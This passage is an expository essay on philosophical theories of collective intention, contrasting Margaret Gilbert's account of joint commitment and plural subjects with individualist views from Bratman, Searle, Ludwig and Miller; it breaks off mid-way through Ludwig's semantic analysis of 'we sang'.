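# Plural Subjects and Joint Commitment: Margaret Gilbert's Account of Collective Intention and Its Individualist Rivals

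## What is in dispute when people say "we intend"

Two people who go for a walk together have a shared intention, also called a collective or joint intention, that two strangers walking side by side lack. People report such an intention when they say "we intend to paint the house" and mean more than that each of them intends to paint it. Almost everyone who works on the subject accepts that shared intention exists, but they disagree about what it consists of. Margaret Gilbert, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, thinks that people who share an intention are bound together by a joint commitment they have created together, and that no collection of individual attitudes amounts to such a commitment. Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford, thinks that individuals' plans are enough if they interlock in the right way.

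Gilbert (1990), in *Walking Together*, approaches the difference by starting with a solitary walk and adding one thing at a time. Sue Jones is out alone on Horsebarn Road when a man in a black cloak begins to walk about a foot away from her. Being close does not mean they are walking together, and it may alarm her. In the next version, she recognises him as Jack Smith, and each wants to get to know the other. Both now have the goal of continuing side by side, but Sue looks worried, so Jack suspects that she would rather be alone, and Jack is a famous recluse, so Sue guesses that he hopes she will turn back. Gilbert thinks that they would still not be walking together if both goals were in the open, even if each had told the other. If Jack drew ahead, he would be foolish to risk losing company he wants, but nothing so far would entitle Sue to rebuke him for it. People who are out on a walk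 together have that entitlement and know that they have it. An ordinary exchange would create it, in which Jack asks whether Sue would mind if he joined her and she says that she would like some company.

Bratman accepts the example and much of what it rules out. In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Bratman (2008) describes two companions walking down Fifth Avenue and a Stranger who keeps pace with them. They avoid bumping into one another, and each does what best serves his or her own ends given what the others are doing. All of this may be out in the open. Game theorists call such a pattern an equilibrium. It can hold between a companion and the Stranger as easily as between the two companions, so it cannot be what makes them companions. Bratman agrees with Gilbert that something more is needed but, unlike her, doubts that entitlements to rebuke are what is missing,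 since two people who meet by accident, walk together very briefly and part may owe each other nothing.

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, used an example with more people for a similar purpose. People are sitting here and there in a park when rain starts, and they all run to a shelter in the middle. Each would run whatever the others did. In the second version, they are a corps de ballet, and the choreography has them converge on the same point with the same movements. Kirk Ludwig, a philosopher of action who sides broadly with Bratman, quotes the passage in full in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior* (2007). He infers that the difference between the two versions must lie in the individuals' intentions, and perhaps their other attitudes, because everything else is the same.

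That last step is a little quick, because the two groups make the same movements but have different pasts. Real dancers have rehearsed and agreed to perform, and Gilbert can locate part of the difference in what they have openly expressed to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* records two further reservations. Some philosophers, influenced by Elizabeth Anscombe, understand intention through intentional action rather than as a psychological attitude. And people might do something jointly, such as ruin an environment, without anyone intending it. Despite these reservations, the dancers intend something that the picnickers do not, and the open question is who or what has that intention.

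### Two readings of one sentence

Ordinary speech already distinguishes "we intend" from "each of us intends". In *Shared intention and personal intentions* (Gilbert, 2009), Alice asks Ben what he is doing in the afternoon. Ben gestures towards Celia and says that they are going shopping. If Alice replied that she understood that Ben intends to go shopping and Celia intends to go shopping, Ben might reasonably be irritated, because that is not what he told her.

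Ludwig calls what Alice heard the distributive reading of a "we" sentence and what Ben meant the collective reading. If we sang the national anthem together, then each of us sang it, but we could each have sung it without singing it together, such as on different days in different towns. For "we intend to sing it", one of the main disputes is whether the collective reading implies that each singer has a matching intention. Gilbert denies that it does.

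Adding knowledge to the distributive reading does not turn it into the collective one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) supposes that you intend to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow, that I do too, and that we both know this. We still do not intend to visit it together. Putting the word "we" inside each person's intention is not enough either, as a case from Ludwig (2015), in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, shows. Four neighbours live around a courtyard. Each has picked the national anthem for an audition and practises at six with the windows open. Each has found out what the other three will sing, but does not know that they have found this out too. So each intends that the four of them sing the anthem together, by joining in at six. At six they do sing it together, as each intended, but they do not do so together intentionally, because none of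 them sees the others as sharing the plan.

"Share" is ambiguous in the same way as "we". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* compares two people who each have a quarter in a pocket, and so share the property of having a quarter, with two people who share a single quarter. The second kind of sharing is the one that needs explaining.

Gilbert argues that a theory of agreements can't explain every shared intention, even though agreement is the most familiar way to form one. In her example, Isobel tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together, and they exchange pleased glances and start on the details. They now intend to go to London, though neither has agreed to anything. Gilbert and Bratman both mostly discuss cases of about this size, with a few particular people and nobody in charge, such as a duet rather than an orchestra under a conductor.

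### Intentions and common knowledge

One notion that every side of the debate uses is intention, which differs from a wish in how it affects later thinking. In Bratman's standard example, from *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022), someone plans to visit a sister in Boston next month. The plan is partial, since it leaves open how to get from the airport to the house. But the traveller must work out in good time how to get to Boston, must rule out options such as a ticket to Paris for the same days, and should not reconsider the plan unless something new turns up. A traveller who ignores these demands is irrational. By contrast, a person can want two incompatible things without making a mistake. Intentions also differ from beliefs, since someone who expects to offend a guest at a party doesn't need to work out how.

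Gilbert describes the same phenomenon as a commitment. A person who has decided to do something, and has not gone back on the decision, has sufficient reason to do it and, other things being equal, ought to. This "ought" is rational, not moral, since people also decide to do wicked things. The person who made such a commitment can end it alone by changing their mind, but Gilbert holds that a shared intention is harder to end.

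The other notion is common knowledge, which David Lewis introduced as a technical term in *Convention* (1969). A fact is common knowledge between two people when each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on. Philosophers still argue over the exact definition, and Gilbert relies on the informal idea that the fact is completely out in the open between them. An early account of shared experience, by the phenomenologist Gerda Walther in 1923, suggests why the series needs to continue. Walther required each person to empathise with the other's experience, identify with it, and be aware of the other's identification, but required nothing further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that one of the two might not realise that the other has that awareness, and then the experience seems not to be shared after all. Wherever the series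 stops, a similar objection can be made one step further up. Gilbert and Bratman both use common knowledge in their accounts, so it cannot be what divides them.

### Why a plural intender seems impossible

"Larry and Meg intend to paint the living room tomorrow" seems to ascribe one intention to Larry and Meg together, rather than a separate one to each. Many philosophers think this appearance must be wrong. Gilbert traces their conviction to what she calls the singularist assumption, that among human beings only single individuals have intentions. If that is true, such sentences either are false or do not mean what they seem to.

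The assumption appeals to people because an intention apparently has to be in something that has a brain or is conscious, and Larry and Meg have two brains and two streams of consciousness, with no third brain or stream between them. Searle required any theory to be consistent with the claim that society consists only of individuals and that all consciousness is in individual brains. Ludwig adds the general principle that a state is mental only if it is conscious or disposes its owner to conscious states. He grants that a conscious mind could conceivably arise from a group, but he sees no reason to think that one ever has, or that anyone who says "we intend" supposes that one has.

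Gilbert replies that an intention of two people will rest on something different from an intention of one. It does not follow that there is no such intention, unless one already assumes that intentions must rest on some feature that only individuals have. The reply is fair, but Gilbert still has to say what the intention of two people rests on. The assumption also does not commit a singularist to thinking that every intention has the form "I intend". Searle held that a single person can have an intention of the form "we intend" and that this form is basic.

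Sociologists disagreed about related questions long before philosophers of action took up the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Émile Durkheim in 1898 explained social facts by a collective consciousness and pointed to crowds whose members cannot make sense of the common emotion through their own feelings, while Max Weber in 1922 gave the decisive role to the attitudes of individuals, each acting on what he or she expects of the others. Wilfrid Sellars, building on R. G. Collingwood, later proposed that individuals have "we-intentions", which differ in form from intentions to act alone and require no group mind. Gilbert's *On Social Facts* (1989) set out her theory of acting together and of the "plural subjects" people form by doing so. Searle's *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990) gave the field its present name, collective intentionality, and claimed that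 collective intentions are primitive. Bratman followed in 1992 with a paper on shared cooperative activity. Hoffman's *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (2003) summarizes the marks of such activity as mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Shared Intentionality* begins its history of research into human cooperation with the 1992 paper. Bratman's 1993 paper dealt with shared intention itself and supplied the term.

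### Four things that "irreducible" can mean

To reduce shared intention is to explain it wholly by the attitudes of individuals, what those attitudes are about, and how they are related. People who say that this cannot be done often mean quite different things.

Some mean, as Searle did, that the concept cannot be defined in individual terms. How much this claims depends on what counts as an individual term. Ludwig is willing to grant that the intentions people have when acting together cannot be built from the intentions they have when acting alone. But he thinks no new concept is needed, because the existing ones are enough to state what is special about what cooperating people intend.

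Others mean that "we" refers to an entity in addition to its members, and that this entity has the intention. The view is tempting because "we" takes the same place in the sentence as "I". Stoutland (2008), in *The Ontology of Social Agency*, ascribes actions, attitudes and reasons to plural agents, like the "they" who played a Mozart quartet. Searle rejected any such agent but insisted that the concept of collective intention is primitive, so one can accept that the concept is irreducible without accepting an extra entity. It is also unclear whether an extra entity would help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines a graduate student in physics whose funding exists because the United States wants to win the space race. The student belongs to the country and does the research, but does not care about the race at all. Membership in a larger agent evidently does not give a person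 the commitment to a common aim that people acting together seem to have.

A third possibility is that shared intention brings norms that individual attitudes do not generate. Gilbert and Bratman came close to isolating this point in their conversation in Phi Beta Kappa's *Two Philosophers Ponder What It Means to Act Together*. Suppose that Bratman puts down his violin in the middle of a quartet while still intending that they play it. On his own theory, Gilbert, at the cello, can tell him that he is being irrational, because he intends an end and neglects the means. Bratman says that the interlocking intentions do not also entitle her to demand that he play, as something he owes her, and that this would need a further source, such as a promise. Gilbert agrees that the intentions do not give her this entitlement. She concludes that they leave out something essential to acting together, while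 he concludes that the demand was never essential.

Finally, irreducibility can be about explanation. Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, holds that "we are storming the Bastille" is enough to explain why someone is rushing forward, even someone who has no personal goal of storming it. Bratman answers that the cellist in the quartet keeps in time with the viola because each player intends that they play and fits his or her plans to those of the others. This explanation does not require beliefs about who owes what to whom. Observers also predict what organisations such as the Federal Reserve will do by ascribing beliefs to them, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the success of these predictions as some evidence that the ascriptions are true. This is weak evidence for irreducibility, since the ascriptions might be true only because of what the members think.

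An argument for one of these claims may not support the others. New norms might arise between Larry and Meg even if they do not form any further entity, and a concept might be indefinable even if everything it applies to consists of individual attitudes. Each argument on either side therefore has to be matched with the claim it supports.

### What would count as an answer

Gilbert and Bratman also have different aims. Gilbert wants to know what people mean when they talk of doing things together, and she links this to Weber's *Verstehen*, the attempt to understand people by learning how they see their own situation. She therefore looks for individually necessary and jointly sufficient conditions for sharing an intention. Bratman's 1993 formula also had roughly this form, though he allowed even then that his conditions might be only sufficient. He now calls his approach a "strategy of sufficiency".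 He describes one structure of individual plans that would play the role of a shared intention, and leaves open whether other structures could play it too.

The difference determines which counterexamples matter. If two people share an intention without having the plans Bratman describes, his conditions are not necessary, but he no longer says they are. To refute him, a critic needs a case in which all his conditions hold and the people still do not share an intention. However, a sufficient condition can include irrelevant parts. Ludwig observes that it remains sufficient if one adds that everyone in the group wears an orange hat. He asks for a minimal condition, one that would no longer be sufficient if any part were removed, because only that would tell us what a shared intention consists of.

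If Bratman succeeds, some shared intentions require no extra entity and no concept beyond those that apply to one person planning alone. That would not tell us what Ben meant when he said that he and Celia were going shopping. Gilbert addresses that question with a stricter claim, that Ben and Celia share the intention if and only if they are jointly committed to intend the shopping trip "as a body". This means roughly that the two of them must act, as far as they can, like one agent who intends it.

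## Joint commitment: how it is made, what it binds people to and how it ends

Gilbert starts from the commitment one person makes by deciding something. In *Joint Commitment*, Gilbert (2015) describes Sophia, who decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso but later, lost in thought, walks the other way. When she notices, she says that she meant to go to Cafe Rosso. Even if she picked the place on a whim, she had decided to go there and had not changed her mind. She has therefore made a mistake, though she answers for it only to herself.

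Gilbert calls this a personal commitment. It comes from the person's own will, unlike a duty that someone acquires without choosing to. A person who has often given food to a homeless neighbour may now have to continue because the neighbour relies on it, even without having decided to. Two people who could save a drowning man only by working out a plan together may be morally required to work one out. They are not yet jointly committed in Gilbert's sense, because a joint commitment, like a personal one, has to come from the wills of the people it binds.

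### From "Shall we?" to a commitment

One morning Gina asks Harry, "Shall we go to the library this afternoon?", and he answers, "Sure." Gilbert points out that from then on Gina can tell anyone who asks that they intend to go. On Gilbert's account, Gina's question expresses her readiness for the two of them to be committed together to the trip, and Harry's answer expresses the same readiness. Each does this openly. Gilbert explains in *Life in Groups* (2023) that this means each intends the expression to be common knowledge between them, or is at least prepared for that. The joint commitment exists once it is common knowledge that both have expressed their readiness, and neither of them was committed to anything before Harry answered.

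People can become jointly committed without speaking. When Isaac notices that Maria can hardly get a heavy suitcase into her car, he runs over to help, and before either speaks they may be jointly committed to getting it in. The parties need not be face to face, and the process can be slow, for instance if someone has to clarify a gesture. A single exchange can also create several joint commitments. In Gilbert's chapter in Schmitt's *Socializing Metaphysics* (2003), Jim asks Rose, "Shall we dance?" and she says yes. They have then made an agreement and accepted a goal together. They have also recognised each other as present, which Gilbert counts as a small joint commitment in itself.

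A person's readiness to make a joint commitment has to be real as well as expressed, so an insincere "Sure" would not meet Gilbert's conditions. She sets aside the general problem of how anyone knows another's mind, and thinks people often do know that someone is ready. Someone can be ready but very reluctant. A person who agrees under threat is ready in her sense as long as they prefer making the commitment to suffering the penalty.

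### Authority and large populations

Gilbert calls a joint commitment basic when everyone involved expresses readiness for that particular commitment. In a non-basic case, the parties have already jointly committed themselves to letting some person or body make further commitments for them. For example, Jane tells Tom to decide where they go, and he agrees. When Tom later chooses a place, he commits them both, although Jane has not expressed readiness to go to that particular place. The parties can limit this authority to certain subjects or ways of deciding.

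It follows that people can be jointly committed without knowing what they are committed to. In one of Gilbert's examples, a man asks his wife whose parents they are visiting this Christmas. They both understand that she decides such things, and he assumes that she has already decided. This could not happen in a basic case, where the parties have to know what they are committing themselves to.

Gilbert thinks that very large populations can also make joint commitments, including basic ones. People can express readiness to be committed with others whom they know only under a description, such as "people living on this island". It must be common knowledge among the islanders that islanders have expressed this readiness, but nobody needs to know who the others are. Those who move away or die stop being parties to the commitment, and newcomers can join when the existing parties, or someone acting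 for them, welcome them.

These conditions are hard to meet on a large scale. On an island of ten thousand people, some will never have expressed readiness, and the rest will find it hard to tell how many have. Gilbert grants that finding this out may take a while, and gives the slowness of basic cases as one reason authority matters. But the authority has to come from a basic joint commitment of the same people, so it reduces how often everyone must express readiness, but they must still do it once.

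Neil Williams has a different complaint about extending the theory to whole societies. In *Against Atomic Individualism in Plural Subject Theory*, he argues that Gilbert generalises from small groups that people join freely, such as two people travelling together, and so her theory distorts or ignores repressive families and societies. Gilbert's remarks on threats partly answer this, since coerced people can be ready in her sense. But they don't help with people who have never been able to express or withhold readiness, such as those born into a regime that never consults them.

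### One commitment and the individual commitments it creates

Gina and Harry now have one commitment between them. *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* describes it as a constraint on the parties "as one", meaning that there is something they together ought to do, other things being equal. As with a personal decision, a contrary wish doesn't count against it, so Harry's preference for staying on the sofa doesn't change what he ought to do. A moral consideration can change what he ought to do. If a neighbour collapses, he should stay and help, though the commitment to go to the library still stands.

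Because they are committed together, each of them is also committed individually. Harry has to do what he can, together with Gina, to get them both to the library. Gilbert distinguishes this from a personal commitment, because Harry didn't create it alone, can't cancel it alone, and answers to Gina as well as to himself if he ignores it. She argues separately that he owes it to Gina to go, since this doesn't follow from the fact that he ought to go. Her argument rests on their having made the commitment together.

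Gina's and Harry's individual commitments both derive from the joint commitment, so neither can exist without the other, and they begin at the same moment unless one person joins later. Bratman's account of shared intention similarly requires the participants' personal intentions to depend on one another to continue, and Gilbert takes the term "persistence-interdependence" from him. Bratman has to add this dependence as a further condition, whereas for Gilbert it follows because the individual commitments derive from the joint one.

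Gilbert expects shared intentions to produce many personal intentions, but she does not think that a shared intention consists of them. In her example, when Will proposes to Xenia a reasonable way of doing what they intend, Xenia is already committed not to reject it capriciously. If they decide that he will get paint from the store, he may form a personal intention to go to the garage and start the car.

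### What "as a body" means

In Gilbert's full formula, Gina and Harry are jointly committed to intend *as a body* to go to the library. Readers have disagreed about what "as a body" describes. Donald Baxter, writing in *The Joint Commitment Account* (Preyer and Peter 2018), applies it to the people, who are jointly committed insofar as they are a body, though he says he is not trying to capture what Gilbert means. Gilbert acknowledges that she once wrote of people being "committed as a body", but in her formula she means the phrase to modify the verb that follows "committed to", so that it describes how Gina and Harry are to intend the trip.

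In the 2003 chapter, Gilbert says that the parties are jointly committed to constitute, as far as possible, a single body that does the thing in question. By 2009 she preferred to say that they are committed to *emulate* a single body, through the actions of each. Two human beings cannot constitute a single body in her sense, as one human being does, but they can to some extent act like one. She thinks the older wording can stand if "constitute" means no more than this. The revision is an improvement, because "constitute" can suggest that Gina and Harry have undertaken to bring a third agent into existence, which they could not do. They can, however, fit their actions together as one person who intended the trip would.

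In Gilbert's latest version, the parties should speak and act, in relevant circumstances, as if they represented a single holder of the intention or goal. Suppose Jack and Jill are jointly committed to the goal of painting the spare room at the weekend. When they talk to each other about the weekend, or speak to someone else for the two of them, they should treat the painting as settled. But if Jill's friend Babs asks what Jill herself is doing, Jill can speak for herself and say that she is helping Jack. The same applies to beliefs. Suppose Betty and Joe are jointly committed to believing as a body that Joe is brilliant at mathematics. Then Betty must not look amazed when he tells her that he will soon prove an important theorem.

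So the parties need to know how one person with the intention would behave. In that respect, they must understand individual intention first, even though Gilbert denies that shared intentions are made of individual ones. The comparison has limits, because Gina and Harry may have to phone each other to agree on a time, which a person acting alone never has to do. Gilbert leaves such details to social convention and the parties' other agreements.

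### How a joint commitment ends

The commitment ends when Gina and Harry have made their trip. Both must take part to end it sooner. Sophia could cancel her lunch because whoever makes a commitment can cancel it, but Gina and Harry jointly made the commitment to go to the library.

Suppose Harry changes his mind at noon and personally decides to stay at home. He is still party to a joint commitment to go, so he asks Gina whether she would mind not going today, and she says that would be fine. Both have now expressed readiness to end the joint commitment, so it ends, along with the individual commitments that derived from it. If Gina had refused, the joint commitment would have remained in force. Harry might still have had good enough reason to stay at home, but he would have been acting against that commitment.

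People also end joint commitments less explicitly. Gina and Harry might each let their library plan drop until it was clear that neither still expected to go, which Gilbert calls "fade-out". The crew of a sinking ship may end their commitment by all jumping overboard without discussing it. If a project needs five people and one of them leaves, the other four may reasonably treat it as over. If Harry deliberately goes to the cinema instead, he has shown that he is willing for the commitment to end, and since there are only two parties, Gina may then be able to end it by herself. In her chapter in Schmitt's volume, Gilbert inclines to the view that his breach leaves this choice to Gina rather than ending the commitment automatically.

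The parties can also agree on an easier exit in advance. A group of climbers may tell their least experienced member that they will all stop as soon as he asks. Or people may commit only to playing around with a football for as long as each feels like it, so a player who walks off does not cancel the commitment. These allowances are plausible, but they make the rule hard to test, because whenever a critic describes someone who leaves freely and without fault, Gilbert can suggest that there was a background understanding. This is convincing only if there is evidence of the understanding besides the fact that nobody minded.

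### Why conditional intentions are not enough

Gilbert's account can be misread as treating Gina's question as a conditional offer, "I'll go if you will", which Harry makes unconditional by accepting. David Velleman developed a theory of this kind from remarks of Gilbert's. Abraham Roth attributed a view of this kind to her and criticised it, and Michael Robins wondered how people could ever become jointly committed unless they were "already 'joined at the hip'". Gilbert admits that she helped to cause the misunderstanding by writing in *On Social Facts* that each party expresses a "conditional commitment" of the will. Her longest reply is in the 2003 chapter, where she uses an example of two women named Phyllis and Claire.

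Phyllis says loudly, in Claire's presence, that she intends to do what she can to bring about their going for a walk, if and only if Claire intends the same. Claire says she intends likewise. The "if" can be understood in two ways. It may be a condition for having the intention at all, in which case each will have one only when the other does, and it is hard to see how either gets one. Or each may already have an intention with an "if" inside it. Such intentions are common. In another of Gilbert's examples, Sally decides to go shopping if and only if the sun comes out, and she is committed to that plan before she knows whether it will. But Sally can find out what to do by looking at the sky, whereas Phyllis and Claire would each have to find out from the other.

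This problem may be solvable, and Gilbert supposes for the sake of argument that both women end up with unconditional intentions to do what they can. Each then has a personal intention, which she can drop by changing her mind. A joint commitment does not consist of two such intentions, and people can be jointly committed without having them. So even if the conditional method works, it does not create a joint commitment.

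In Gilbert's own account, the parties express their readiness without attaching a condition. Because they know how joint commitments work, each understands that theirs will exist if and only if the other does the same, and neither has to express this. Similarly, two people who sign a joint lease don't write "if you sign too" beside their signatures, though both know that one signature is not enough.

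This removes the puzzle about how the conditions could be met. But the argument that two personal intentions are the wrong result will persuade only those who already think that one party cannot cancel a shared intention alone. A singularist can hold that the shared intention consists only of the two personal intentions, and admit that either party can therefore cancel it.

### Does making a joint commitment already require one?

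Gina and Harry's exchange looks like something they do together. If acting together always requires a joint commitment, and people must act together to make one, then nobody could ever make the first. Raimo Tuomela, Deborah Tollefsen and Hans Bernhard Schmid have each raised a version of this objection. It is more pressing because Gilbert also thinks that telling someone something, or even catching someone's eye, usually involves a joint commitment.

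Gilbert can reply that each person expresses readiness individually. Gina directs her expression at Harry and he directs his at her, and their common knowledge consists of what each of them knows. Gilbert thinks that a promise already involves a joint commitment, so she has reason not to say that people make joint commitments by exchanging promises. The parties also do not have to recognise each other jointly beforehand, because the expressions that commit them to a goal can create that recognition at the same moment. If Isaac takes hold of the suitcase and Maria makes room for him, neither has to be doing something joint until both have made their readiness plain. The reply works as long as people can make their readiness plain without already being jointly committed to communicate.

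Gilbert's account of what the parties express may also be circular. Each expresses readiness *to be jointly committed*, so each must already have the concept of joint commitment. Gilbert accepts this, and adds that people can have a concept without being able to put it into words. The requirement means that nobody could learn what a joint commitment is just by being told how people make one. People can still make joint commitments, just as couples can marry even though they need the concept of marriage to do so.

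Williams asks where people get the concepts and the means of communication that joint commitment requires. He imagines shouting and gesturing to warn a man that a tiger is creeping up behind him. If the man had never seen another human being, he would probably not recognise this as an attempt to tell him anything. Williams infers that people who can form joint commitments must already have lived in a society, which on Gilbert's theory is a product of joint commitments. Gilbert answered in 1989 that people need only grasp the right concepts, which she suggested might be innate. In *The conditions of collectivity*, Stahl (2014) uses Gilbert's own arguments to reach a conclusion close to Williams's, that collective intentionality depends on complex social practices and so is not a basic social phenomenon.

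Williams may well be right about the man and the tiger, but Gina and Harry grew up among other people, so it is not circular to explain their afternoon plan by a joint commitment they made that morning. His argument is a stronger objection to Gilbert's larger claim that joint commitment is the structure of the "social atom", the smallest unit of social life. If people need a society before they can make joint commitments, joint commitments cannot explain how societies began.

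### Does the notion explain anything?

Seumas Miller, who has his own individualist theory of joint action, finds the notion of joint commitment obscure. In his review of Gilbert's collection *Joint Commitment* (2014), he first questions the step from readiness to commitment. If one person tells another that he is ready to commit himself to doing something alone, he has not yet committed himself, and the other has only learned that he is ready. It is unclear why two such announcements should create a commitment when one does not.

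Part of the answer is that someone who is ready to decide still has to decide, and can do so alone, while someone who is ready for a joint commitment has no further step to take alone. Once the other person has also expressed readiness, Gilbert asks, what more could be necessary? This deals with the apparent gap between readiness and commitment, but it does not explain why expressing readiness to each other should give both people a reason to act.

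Miller also asks what kind of commitment this is. Sophia makes an error when she walks the wrong way, but she violates nobody's rights. Joint commitments are supposed to bring rights and obligations, so they must involve more than the possibility of error, but Gilbert denies that these rights and obligations are moral. They cannot come from friendship, law or convention either, since strangers can act together when none of these applies. Miller wonders whether the only remaining option is a special kind of commitment found in all and only joint actions, in which case Gilbert has named what she needed to explain without explaining it. Her description of a joint commitment as an "instruction" to the parties also puzzles him, because instructions come from someone with a mind and she does not think that the group has a conscious mind of its own. He suggests that perhaps each party instructs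 all the others.

Gilbert defends joint commitment as only a short step from personal decision. Anyone who accepts that Sophia can bind herself by deciding already accepts that a will can create a reason to act. Joint commitment adds that two people's wills can together create such a reason for both of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a worry about this addition, that only a person's own intentional states seem able to commit that person to a course of action. But Harry's own will did help to commit him, though it was not enough without Gina's.

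Some philosophers doubt even the first step, arguing that people cannot bind themselves by a decision they are free to reverse. In *Life in Groups*, Gilbert replies that this conflicts with how people ordinarily understand their decisions. She adds that the argument does not extend to joint commitment, because two or more people must make matching expressions to create one and, normally, all of them must agree to end it. This second reply is good for Harry alone, since he cannot release himself. It is weaker for Gina and Harry together, because they can agree to cancel the trip as freely as Sophia can cancel her lunch. This matters because, on Gilbert's account, the constraint falls first on the two of them together.

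Gilbert also defends joint commitment by arguing that an everyday agreement is itself a joint commitment to a plan, so anyone who wants to understand agreements has to accept joint commitments, whatever they think about shared intention. Miller, by contrast, thinks that when people have made an agreement, it is the obvious source of any rights and obligations between them, and joint commitment looks superfluous. The example of Gina and Harry cannot settle this disagreement, because they made an agreement.

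Miller describes a case of joint action without joint commitment. John and Mary are strangers in adjacent locked hotel rooms and cannot communicate. A machine in the wall between them will give each a bar of chocolate if both insert their keys within five minutes. It is common knowledge between them, perhaps through a third party, that each wants the chocolate and can insert a key. Both do so. Miller counts this as a joint action, although neither has expressed anything to the other, as a joint commitment would require. If a fly distracted John and he missed the deadline, Mary would be annoyed, but John's only failure would be one of rationality, and he would not have violated any right of hers.

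The case shows that people can coordinate successfully without a joint commitment, which Gilbert has no reason to deny. She would say that John and Mary are not acting together, just as Sue and Jack were not when each merely had the goal of continuing side by side. Bratman could agree, since in his Fifth Avenue example the walkers coordinate just as openly with the Stranger without acting together.

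## Plural subjects: whether "we" names something over and above its members

Once Gina and Harry have agreed to go to the library, they are what Gilbert calls a plural subject. By her definition, people constitute a plural subject if and only if they are jointly committed with one another in some way, whether to an intention, a belief, a goal or a rule. So Gina and Harry do not have to do anything more to become one, and they stop being one when their last joint commitment ends.

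Gilbert does not mean a group mind by "plural subject", though some readers have worried that she does, because the word "subject" suggests something that thinks. She wrote in 2015 that no new centre of consciousness arises when people jointly commit themselves, "insofar as I understand what it would be for this to happen".

### From Durkheim's wholes to joint commitment

Gilbert's early language encouraged the worry. Her Oxford doctoral thesis (Gilbert 1978) compared several conceptions of social science and judged Durkheim's the best partial characterisation. Durkheim thought that a combination can have properties that its elements lack. In *The Rules of Sociological Method*, he compared society to a living cell, which contains only chemical particles. No atom of hydrogen or carbon is alive, so he concluded that life must belong to the cell as a whole. In the same way, he argued, individuals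 combine into a "synthesis sui generis", a combination of its own kind, and social facts belong to the society and not to its members.

Gilbert's *On Social Facts* proposed that the central human social phenomena all involve plural subjects. She wrote that people who form a group become a whole or unit of a special kind, which is close to Durkheim's phrase. Twenty years later, in 2009, she was much more cautious, writing that the label "plural subject" should not be thought to imply anything about what exists, other than that certain people are jointly committed.

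This is more a change of emphasis than a retraction. Joint commitment already appears in the 1989 book, and Gilbert says she relied on it increasingly until 1996. As it came to explain what unites the members of a group, she had less need to call them a whole. Sheehy, in *Plural Subject Theory*, calls Gilbert a realist about groups because she thinks groups cannot be analysed out of our best explanations of social life. She can be a realist in that sense without positing anything beyond Gina and Harry, since an explanation of their afternoon may have to mention their joint commitment, which is a fact about the two of them.

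Gilbert, then, asserts three of the four things that "irreducible" can mean. She holds that nobody can define joint commitment using only the commitments of single individuals, that it brings norms which personal intentions do not, and that social theory needs it to explain social life fully. She answers appeals to Ockham's razor, the advice not to multiply entities beyond necessity, by saying that even Ockham would approve of the notion if it is necessary. She doesn't assert the fourth, that "we" refers to an entity in addition to the members. When she says that Larry and Meg intend to paint the living room, she attributes the intention to the two of them, not to a third entity.

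Gilbert separates her definition from a conjecture about language, that sentences such as "We want to win" often refer to people who are jointly committed. Jansen (2018), in *We are no Plural Subject*, criticizes an earlier, broader version of the conjecture, that a central use of "we" is to refer to a plural subject that exists or that the speaker anticipates. He argues that it cannot account for some facts of syntax, and that the intimacy people hear in "we" comes from something other than joint commitment. An example also suggests that "we" does not itself imply joint commitment. In "We grew up in different countries and now we intend to marry," both uses of "we" refer to the same couple, but growing up in different countries requires no joint commitment. If the second half implies one, the implication probably comes from "intend to marry". Gilbert can accept this and keep her theory of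 what the couple's intention is.

### Blocking the way

If there is no third thing beyond the two people, it may seem puzzling how they can have an intention that is not simply his and hers. The lecture notes *Are There Joint Commitments?* suggest a comparison. One large person can block the way of someone sprinting through an airport, and so can several people ambling side by side. The runner could get past any one of the several, so "block the way" is true of them collectively but not individually. Philosophers call this plural predication, and it does not require any object beyond the people themselves.

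The notes propose that "are committed" works the same way. A joint commitment would be an ordinary commitment that two or more people have collectively. They also propose that joint commitment is irreducible, but treat this as a minor point, since many collective phenomena, including some in biology, may also have no informative reduction.

Plural predication does not establish irreducibility, though. If five walkers leave no gap wide enough for a person, their sizes and positions determine that they are blocking the corridor. Similarly, on Gilbert's own theory, Gina and Harry are jointly committed because of what each of them has done and knows. The content of the readiness they express is what resists reduction, because Gilbert doubts that anyone can helpfully break down the notion of readiness to be jointly committed. Her irreducible concept therefore applies to people because of ordinary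 facts about them.

Gilbert still has to argue that commitment is more like blocking than like dying, because not everything that is true of one person can be true of several people collectively. One question in the notes is whether there are collective infections, addictions or deaths. When Jessica says, "Shall we meet at six?" and Joe says, "Sure", they may have acquired one commitment between them, or each may have made a separate commitment to the other. According to the notes, Gilbert does not prove that they share one commitment.

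A further difficulty is why Gina and Harry's collective commitment should commit each of them to the other, when none of the five walkers individually blocks the corridor. A collective property can have consequences for each member, so the notes go too far in calling it inconsistent to say both that the commitment is collective and that each person is committed. If a couple together owe a bank money, the law may let the bank collect all of it from either of them. But this depends on what owing is, not on the grammar of "they owe", and Gilbert similarly has to derive the individual commitments from the nature of joint commitment.

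### Ludwig's analysis of "we sang"

Ludwig uses nearly the same example to argue against group agents. Two people can block a doorway by accident. If "they" in "They blocked the doorway" named a group that did the blocking, we would have to accept a new agent whenever two people got in the way. *Collective Intentional Behavior from the Standpoint of Semantics* (Ludwig 2007) sets out a theory of such sentences on which only individuals act.

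Ludwig starts from Donald Davidson's analysis of sentences about one person's actions. "Brutus stabbed Caesar violently with a knife" means that there was a stabbing, its agent was Brutus, its object was Caesar, it was violent, and it was done with a knife. "Brutus stabbed Caesar" follows because it only drops the last two conditions. Ludwig adds that the event must have no other agent. If two people each build half of a house, neither can say "I built the house", though they can say "We built it".

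The distributive and collective readings of "we sang" then differ only in the order of "each of us" and "there was an event". Leaving out tense, they are:

> Distributive: (each *x* of us)(∃*e*)(*x* and nobody else is an agent of *e*, and *e* is a singing)
>
> Collective: (∃*e*)(each *x* of us and nobody else is an agent of *e*, and *e* is a singing)

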